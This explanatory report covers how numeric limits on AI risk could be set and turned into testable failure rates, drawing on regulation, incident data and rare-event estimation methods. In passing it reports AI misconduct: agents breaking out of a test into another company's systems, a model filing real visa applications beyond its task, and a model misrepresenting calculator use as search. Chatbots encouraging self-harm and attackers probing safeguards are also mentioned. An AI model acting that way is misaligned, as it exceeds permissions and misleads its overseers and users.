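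Separate assessors can't easily steer the total towards a convenient answer, but their errors multiply. If five assessors each estimate a 1 in 10 chance of success at their step when it is really 3 in 10, the combined estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the true figure is about 1 in 400. The fuel depot analysis that implied a tank needed no alarms used the same method. An attacker who has managed the first four steps is also probably more capable than average, and so more likely to succeed at the fifth.

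Some participants at the summit worried that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it. Setting a limit on AI risk means deciding how much a life is worth, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgements implicitly every time they release a model. Publishing a number at least lets other people challenge the judgements, provided the company or regulator also publishes the reasoning.

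### What companies and governments use instead

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are based on capability thresholds, mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to add safeguards, or pause if it can't make them adequate. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that the companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds" but defined them by capability. At least one company was planning to take likelihood into account.

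European law sets no numeric limit on the probability of harm from AI. Under the EU's AI Act, the risk that remains in a high-risk system must be "judged to be acceptable", and measures for the most powerful general-purpose models must reflect the severity and probability of the risks. The Act identifies those models by a training-computation threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires each company to write its own criteria for accepting a risk. The company must define tiers of risk by capability and may add risk estimates, but the code sets no maximum probability of harm.

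Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it has four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. None of them includes a probability of harm. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to future laws.

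The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Those standards could include a numeric limit, but the published commitments do not require one. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, an auditor can check whether a company's controls work as intended, but not whether the remaining risk is low enough.

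### Who should choose the level

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the limits, because the people at risk are mostly outside the companies. The experts in the survey preferred shared responsibility for setting them.

| Statement | Average score (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
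| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numeric ranges | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Almost a third of those who rated the statement about numbers neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. The experts were evenly split on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. The survey dates from autumn 2024. Schuett and colleagues warn that its heavy focus on thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

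The survey did not ask the experts what probability of harm they would accept, and neither did the accompanying public consultation, which had 45 participants. One participant wrote about risk-based thresholds that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The closest model for a better survey is the 1978 survey of the League of Women Voters, which asked directly for acceptable levels of risk. Even a good survey might not settle a limit on the probability of extinction, since few people have a firm view on whether one in 100 million is acceptable but one in ten million is not.

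Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". He also said that the head of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. Behrens and Özcan point out that other industries often got their limits after disasters. The United States, for example, introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several major dams failed.

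Competition is another reason not to leave the limit to companies. Fortune (2026) reports Russell's view that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm" but can't alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. So a company that adopted a strict limit by itself might fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer.

### Limits on extinction and limits on deaths among users

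Astronauts and taxi passengers can weigh a risk against its benefits to them and decline it, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction, which also falls on people who never use AI and those not yet born. HSE's limit for the public is a tenth of its limit for workers, but this adjustment for lack of consent doesn't account for the number of people who would die at once.

Methods from other industries give very different limits for an event that would kill all eight billion people:

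| Method | Highest yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Expected deaths may equal lives saved, if AI prevented 1 percent of the world's 60 million yearly deaths | 1 in 13,000 |
| The same, with the extra weight for large accidents that American nuclear advisers proposed in 1980 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk to one person | 1 in 1 million |
| Russell's suggestion | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |
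| HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people at an industrial site, tightened in proportion to the deaths | 1 in 800 billion |

HSE warned against applying its industrial limit to very different risks, and the assumed benefit of AI in the first two rows is invented. Still, the strictest limit is about 60 million times lower than the loosest, and most of the difference comes from value judgements. Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year looks strict as a limit on individual risk, because it is a hundredth of what HSE calls broadly acceptable, but lenient as a limit on societal risk, because it corresponds to 80 expected deaths a year. Neither measure counts the people who would never be born after an extinction. Someone who cares about them would want a lower limit for extinction than the same calculation gives for eight billion separate deaths.

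A limit on deaths among users also allows for correction. If driverless taxis kill more people than expected, the regulator can measure the excess, take the fleet off the road and tighten the rules. Aviation's limit of one in a billion is credible largely because of this kind of experience. An extinction would leave no one to record it, so the record can only ever show zero events. By the rule of three, even a century without an extinction would show with 95 percent confidence only that the average yearly risk had been below about 3 percent, so a regulator would have to rely almost entirely on calculated estimates.

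## Which inputs to a derivation exist for general-purpose AI

A regulator who adopted Russell's limit, or any other, would still have to turn it into a failure rate that developers could test. Other industries did this with a record of past harm, a measure of use, a list of hazards and an estimate of how often each hazard hurts someone. Their equipment also stayed the same long enough for engineers to measure it. For general-purpose AI, none of these inputs is complete at the end of 2026, although AI companies could supply some of them.

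### The record of harm

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of media reports about harm involving AI. Its yearly total rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to TIME reporter Booth (2026). For 2025, Globaia gives a total of 362, citing Stanford's AI Index, while TechRound gives 346 and lists deepfakes as the largest group.

An incident count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these factors for conversations in which chatbots encouraged American users to commit suicide or harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching database entries for 2024, which represented two harms, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025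 harms. Six of the 12 described individual people and three described safety tests. The other three were composites, including one drawn from an OpenAI statement about its users, and presumably account for most of the estimated harms. The increase therefore probably comes from new disclosures and is not evidence that chatbots became five thousand times more harmful.

The databases also miss some kinds of harm more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that media coverage over-represents large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone would report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives a malware campaign one record regardless of how many victims it has, and its largest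 block of records comes from a single research site. Its compilers say that none of their counts estimates how common failures are.

Developers have better records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse what companies keep internal. Mandatory reporting does little to fix this. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but the reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

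Even a serious breach can fall outside these rules. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The number of known incidents then rose because other developers searched for similar ones and quickly found some that nobody had noticed or disclosed, as Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*.

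The federal process for reporting AI incidents is still being designed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing couldn't load a practice government form, found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. After Anthropic disclosed this in October, the White House's AI task force said developers must report incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process.

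Court cases can provide much more detail, including whole conversations. Several families have sued over suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots, alleging that the companies' safeguards were inadequate. But a lawsuit requires a harm that someone has linked to AI, a plaintiff willing to sue and a company worth suing, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of harms. Courts also have no reason to ask how many similar conversations ended safely.

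### Units of exposure

To calculate a rate of harm, a regulator has to divide the number of harms by the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers self-driving cars the one area of AI where this largely works, because companies record the miles driven. Santoro also cites an estimate that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects.

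Developers of general-purpose AI could count several things. Suppose a company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) cause ten harmful failures in a month.

| Unit | Amount in the month | Failure rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query to the model | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | A spelling question counts as much as a command to delete files |
| Conversation | 2 million | 1 in 200,000 | One may have two messages and another thousands |
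| Agent hour | 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 | The rate changes with the model's speed |
| Completed task | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | Abandoned tasks drop out, though failures may be common in them |

If the company makes its agents twice as fast, the same million tasks take 250,000 hours. The failure rate per hour doubles, although users get the same work done with the same ten failures. Aviation's flight hour has a similar weakness for air taxis on short trips. Completed tasks are probably the best unit for agents, provided the company also counts attempts and separates tasks by what the agent can affect, such as a draft document or a bank account. For a chatbot that someone confides in over thousands of messages, a year of use by one person makes more sense than any of the four.

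A company can count all of these on its own servers, but no law requires it to publish the totals. Nobody can count them for models that people download and run themselves. According to Matias and Zhang, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments. A download count doesn't show whether someone used an agent once or left it running for a year.

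### Hazards that nobody listed

Railway engineers can list the hazards of a level crossing because they know what it is for. For each function, such as lowering the barrier, they consider what happens if it fails, comes late or happens at the wrong time. Users decide the functions of a general-purpose model, and every new tool they connect to it adds more. For example, a model that drafts emails can embarrass someone, and connecting a tool that lets it send them means it can also leak a client's files.

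The visa applications show how a list of failures and their consequences can miss what an agent does. An engineer analysing a form-filling agent might well have listed "practice page fails to load", but would probably have written "task stops" as the consequence. Instead, the agent found another way to finish the task. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why fault trees are insufficient for AI: the system can create paths to failure that are not in the diagram. The paper adds that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid.

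The general formula also needs a count of failure types. Engineers could check the British guess of a hundred against an aircraft's actual failure conditions, but there is no finished list for a general-purpose model. A regulator could avoid needing a count by limiting the total rate of harm, as the railways do for train control, but developers would still have to show that the total included hazards they hadn't thought of.

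### Attackers and failure rates

A constant failure rate makes sense when the conditions that cause a failure arise by chance. Suppose a safeguard wrongly allows 1 in 10,000 differently worded requests for help with a cyberattack. An attacker who tries 10,000 wordings has about a 63 percent chance of finding one that works. That wording may work nearly every time until the company blocks it. If the attacker shares it with 1,000 people who each use it ten times, the safeguard could fail up to 10,000 times. At the original rate, the same number of requests would produce about one failure.

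If testers send 30,000 harmful requests and an AI system's safeguard stops them all, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 for similar requests. That bound doesn't apply to attackers' requests, which are deliberately different. American nuclear regulators left sabotage out of their numeric goals, but an AI regulator who left out misuse would exclude much of what current AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

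### From failure to harm

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure then causes harm. Estimating the second requires records of failures that did no damage. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting these near misses, while reporting in healthcare AI and content moderation is less standardised. The paper recommends collecting this data from the organisations that use AI, because public databases mostly contain cases where something visibly went wrong.

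The 20 visa applications were near misses, because the government processed none of them, and published sets of near misses are rare. If the applications were independent, the rule of three would put the chance of harm below about 15 percent. But they all repeated one mistake at one department, so they are closer to a single observation. The chance of harm also depends on who receives the output. A wrong answer about a drug dose is harmless in a student's practice quiz but could kill a patient if a nurse acts on it.

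### Systems that change

Developers often replace their models, and between replacements they change the instructions, tools and safeguards around them. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this makes a standard average time between failures insufficient, because the ways the system can fail keep changing. UN rules for driverless vehicles avoid part of this problem by excluding systems that modify themselves as they drive.

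For common failures that are noticed quickly, heavy use can provide enough data even when a version is in service only briefly. If agents complete a million tasks a month and a version stays unchanged for six months, six million tasks without a failure would show a rate below 1 in 2 million. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each made 1,500 flights a year would need four years to make six million flights. The six-month record wouldn't cover harms that take longer to appear, or more dangerous work that customers later start doing with the same version.

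### Estimating the missing numbers

A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer writes in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* that safety engineers usually have years of failure data and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks. Several groups have tried to derive the missing inputs from benchmarks by modelling.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the probabilistic risk assessment that nuclear engineers use. Assessors work through a classification of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect, rather than a list of components. They trace paths from these to possible harms, and from harms back to what would make them possible. They then assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Each band spans about a factor of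 ten, so likelihood multiplied by severity can vary about a hundredfold within the same pair of bands. The method documents assumptions that a company might otherwise leave unstated, but the likelihoods are still mostly judgements.

SaferAI, a research organisation, has produced more specific numbers for cyberattacks. Its researchers regard a model's capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate and not as measures of risk, a distinction that Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then built nine models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each multiplies four factors:

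**yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

In an invented example, 1,000 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $100,000 of damage. The damage totals $100 million a year. If AI lets each gang make 30 attempts a year and succeed in 10 percent of them, the total triples to $300 million.

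Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, from police, industry and media reports. They split the probability of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. To add AI, they used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They then drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

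Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and answered twice with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to the simulated experts, who assumed that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. The reduction may therefore be an artefact of the method. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

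### How far the experts agreed

The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew with the AI's assumed ability. Ideally, an expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's would give a wide range. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged 0.38, and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

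The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, so if all three were 70 percent too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

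Nobody has checked the models against actual losses. One expert reviewed the simulated estimates for plausibility, which can catch an absurd number but can't show that a reasonable-looking one is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which several SaferAI researchers co-wrote, acknowledges that even cyberattack records are too poor for easy validation, and that the catastrophes such models are meant to predict have not happened. A language model used to estimate the risks of language models may also share the blind spots of the systems it is assessing.

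Jackson and colleagues describe two other weaknesses. The first is that most risk models treat their inputs as independent, though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten inputs have 45 pairs that could be correlated, too many for experts to estimate well. The second is that a risk model covers only the scenarios someone chose, so its total may be only a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a limit, but it can't show that the system meets the limit, as a developer would have to.

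### Whether to ask about the outcome directly

A critic of the SaferAI models argued, in an online exchange with their developers, that it would be better to show experts the AI system and ask how much damage they expect. Multiplying fixed factors leaves out reactions that could dominate the result. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence. An expert asked about the total can take both into account. In the critic's view, agreement on the narrow questions also does little to validate the model, because experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree with how the model connects the steps.

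SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that in older studies of expert judgement, breaking a question into parts improved the answers. They conceded that those studies might not apply to their kind of model. They also argued that experts asked for a total may each imagine a different attack, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or the question. A model with separate steps shows where the risk comes from, which helps a company decide what to protect. They accepted that assuming fixed defences and independent factors was a serious limitation, and wanted to use both methods and compare them. One scenario with human experts had already taken eight weeks and $10,000.

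The reply is convincing about what the steps are useful for, but it doesn't establish that they give a more accurate total, which a numeric limit needs. A fair test would be to have two groups of experts predict next year's losses from a common type of attack, one directly and the other step by step. This would show which method works better for ordinary crime, but not for an attack that has never happened.

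### A medical triage assistant

The difficulties are smaller when the same kind of AI model has only one job. For example, a hospital might use an AI assistant instead of nurses to sort telephone callers into emergency, same-day and routine cases.

| Input | Where the hospital gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Callers who turn out to be emergencies | 5,000 a year |
| Human baseline | Nurses' ratings, checked against later diagnoses | 2 percent of emergencies rated too low |
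| Hazards | The possible wrong outputs | Rating too low, rating too high, no rating |
| Chance that a low rating causes a death | Review of past cases | 1 in 50 |
| Stability | The hospital's contract with the supplier | No changes without a new test |

The nurses rate 100 emergencies too low each year, and two of those callers die as a result. If the hospital wants the assistant to halve that number, the general formula gives:

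**1 death a year / (5,000 emergencies × 0.02) = 0.01**

The assistant may therefore rate at most 1 percent of emergencies too low. By the rule of three, 300 recorded emergency calls without such a mistake would show this with 95 percent confidence. An assistant with a true rate of half a percent would pass that test only about a fifth of the time, so the hospital would do better with a longer test that allows a few mistakes, and it has enough calls to run one.

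Real hospitals are not quite ready for this because, as Santoro notes, most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI. He also describes three possible units of exposure in healthcare: each model output, each clinician decision made in response to an output, or each patient visit in which AI plays any part. Each unit gives a different rate for the same harms. Better record-keeping would solve the counting problem, but finding out whether the AI caused a bad outcome would still require comparing patients treated with and without it. Santoro also wants the rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status, since a good average can hide poor results for one group.

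The 1 percent limit also applies only to this job. If callers start asking the assistant what dose of a drug to take, it can fail in ways that the table's three wrong outputs don't cover, so the hospital has to block those questions or derive a separate limit for them.

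## Dividing a societal risk limit into failure budgets per use

The hospital could turn a tolerable number of deaths into a permitted error rate because it knew how many emergency calls it received. The same arithmetic works for a chatbot with a billion users. A failure budget per use is the failure probability allowed in a single use so that the total over all uses stays within a limit:

**budget per use = tolerable harms a year / (uses a year × probability that a failure causes the harm)**

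The number of tolerable harms is set for one developer and one type of harm, so a regulator first has to divide the societal total. Suppose it tolerates 1,000 deaths a year from all chatbots. With a billion users, each user's yearly risk of death is one in a million, which HSE calls broadly acceptable. If the regulator allots half of the total to one developer and splits that half equally among five types of harm, the developer's limit is 100 deaths a year from each type.

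### Bad advice to a billion users

Suppose one of the five is dangerous advice about medicines, and a billion people each use the chatbot ten times a day, or 3.65 trillion times a year in total. Suppose also that only one failure in a thousand kills someone, because most people ignore the advice, check it or recover.

**100 / (3.65 × 10¹² × 0.001) = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per use**

That is one failure in about 36 million uses, which still permits 100,000 failures a year, or 274 a day. By the rule of three, about 110 million failure-free trials would show with 95 percent confidence that the chatbot meets the budget. If generating and grading a reply cost one cent, the test would cost $1.1 million, which a large developer could easily afford.

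The trials would have to be independent and represent real use. Most real uses have nothing to do with medicines, so most of the trials would be wasted. If 1 use in 1,000 concerns medicines and the dangerous advice can appear only there, the budget is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per question about medicines, and 110,000 trials are enough. The permitted number of failures stays the same. This saving depends on the developer correctly identifying where the failure can occur.

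Once the chatbot is in service, its users supply 110 million trials every 16 minutes, so the remaining difficulty is recognising the failures. If a grading model wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000, it will flag 11,000 harmless replies in that time, along with the three real failures expected if the chatbot fails at exactly the permitted rate.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time.

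| Input | Original value | Alternative values | Resulting budget per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable deaths a year | 100 | 10 or 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ or 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Uses a day | 10 billion | 100 billion or 2.5 billion | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chance that a failure kills | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ or 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

A tenfold change in any input changes the budget tenfold, so the least-known input matters most. Developers can count uses. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that ChatGPT users sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. With just over 700 million weekly users, each sent an average of three or four a day. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users by mid-2026. Ten uses a day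 per user is therefore a high estimate, but probably by less than a factor of four.

Estimates of the chance that a failure kills someone could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, because records of near misses are scarce. People may also disagree by a factor of ten or more about how many deaths are tolerable, but collecting data won't settle that.

### Estimating rare failures before release

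*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for making its trials resemble real use. The researchers cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often a grading model finds any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they repeat the count on real traffic.

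OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Its forecasts of how often behaviours would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, instead of the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real settings, which engineers can reduce. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

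OpenAI says that in its experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The budget for bad medical advice is about 180 times smaller than that. When a behaviour is much too rare for the number of trials, the trials nearly always contain no examples of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that plain sampling then can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

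In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each trial by measuring the probability that each query would produce a harmful reply, even if the model had refused it so far. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and answer it once. The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that one of four Claude models would reply with a particular harmful sentence.

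They then took a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries, fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to predict the highest probability among as many as 90,000 queries. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the predicted highest probability moves closer to zero by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4, so the line predicts a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

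The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these misses were probably differences between two negligible probabilities, because the average absolute errors were below 0.02.

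Jones and colleagues never predicted more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample. Going from 1,000 queries to a year of the chatbot's use would span more than nine orders of magnitude. They also assumed the test queries came from the same distribution as the real ones, which is unrealistic when attackers adapt.

Later work has mostly tried to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered version and correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a particular harmful reply 1 time in 10 and the original would give it 1 time in 100,000, each such reply counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires access to the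 model's weights.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion chance of replying harmfully to one request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For an innocent-looking paraphrase, the chance was 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher. A test that uses only one wording of each question could therefore badly underestimate the failure rate.

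Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, instead search for the inputs that cause failures, test those heavily, and correct the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. On variations of school maths problems, this method needed up to 156 times fewer trials than random testing because the failures were concentrated in certain inputs. In one problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of a small OpenAI model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

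Outsiders can do something similar without access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the worst replies, generate similar ones and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, a reply first seen after six rounds has a probability of about one in a million. They used as few as 200 trials to measure how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote excessively long replies. But the prompts were artificial strings of words, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Researchers also need a fair way to compare such methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that the usual scores are undefined for an estimate of zero, which plain sampling usually gives.

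OpenAI's method represents real use but can't detect very rare failures, while the methods that reach lower probabilities mostly use artificial questions. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two by oversampling risky real conversations and correcting for the oversampling. This seems feasible for medical advice, since a developer can pick out conversations about medicines, but it is harder for a failure that nobody has thought of.

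### A single catastrophe

Now suppose the harm is one catastrophe, which the regulator limits to a chance of one in a million per year, and that any failure would cause it. With the same number of uses:

**10⁻⁶ / (3.65 × 10¹² × 1) = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ per use**

Showing this by testing would take about 10¹⁹ failure-free trials, equivalent to three million years of use by a billion people. Extrapolating from a smaller test wouldn't help much, because a million trials would be 13 orders of magnitude too few.

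Even if someone could measure the probability of catastrophe per use, its meaning would be unclear. A budget per use assumes that every use has the same tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, but a request for a soup recipe has no such chance. The danger is more likely to come from a few people trying to build a weapon, or from a fault in the model that affects millions of conversations at once. If additional recipe requests doubled the total number of uses, the budget per use would halve even though the danger had not changed.

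A better unit for misuse is the serious attempt. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get the model's help with an attack, and 1 in 100 of those who get it go on to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards may then fail on one attempt in ten million:

**10⁻⁶ / (1,000 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁷ per attempt**

For a fault in the model itself, the natural unit is the release. Under a limit of 1 in a million per year, a developer with four releases a year could allow each a 1 in 4 million chance of containing a fault that causes a catastrophe. Testing can't confirm this number because each release happens only once, and it can't confirm a budget for attacks because attackers adapt. But both budgets apply to specific events, so a developer can make an argument about them, such as why a particular release doesn't contain such a fault.

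### Copies that fail together

Airliner parts wear out at different times, so random failures are spread across the fleet. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. Taking a majority vote over several runs of the model doesn't solve this. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, voting removed incidental errors, and the remaining failures were even more concentrated on particular inputs. An update can also introduce the same new fault for every user on the same day.

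Engineers describe shared failures with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from events that disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1 to 10 percent for well-designed redundant equipment. The values are higher for parts that share their environment, maintenance or design, and copies of an AI model share all of their design.

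The chatbot's budget for medical advice allows 100,000 failures a year. Suppose a fraction β of these come from bad updates, and the rest occur separately. A bad update makes 1 reply in 10,000 dangerous, and the developer withdraws it after a day. By then it has caused a million failures and, at one death per thousand failures, 1,000 deaths. The yearly frequency of bad updates that keeps the total at 100,000 failures is:

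**β × 100,000 / 1,000,000 = β / 10**

The last column below gives large accidents extra weight, as American nuclear advisers proposed in 1980, so that 1,000 deaths at once count as about 4,000.

| Share of failures from bad updates (β) | Deaths in a year without a bad update | Bad update killing 1,000 | Average deaths a year | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Never | 100 | 100 |
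| 10 percent | 90 | Once in 100 years | 100 | 130 |
| 50 percent | 50 | Once in 20 years | 100 | 250 |
| 100 percent | 0 | Once in 10 years | 100 | 400 |

The chatbot meets its budget in every row, because correlation concentrates deaths in rare, large events without changing the expected total. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is once in 5,000 years. If a regulator applied that limit to chatbots, even the 10 percent row would exceed it by a factor of 50. Correlation also makes a good record weaker evidence of safety. If all failures came from bad updates, about nine years in ten would pass without a death.

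A developer can reduce the size of these events by releasing each update to 1 percent of users first. If the developer found the fault within a day, the same bad update would kill about 10 people instead of 1,000. This works only for faults that show up quickly.

Spreading use over several developers helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

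Forecasting tests come closer to measuring that. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although some answers may have been in the training data. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents using the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Nobody has measured whether dangerous failures are as correlated as these forecasting errors.

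### Tasks with many steps

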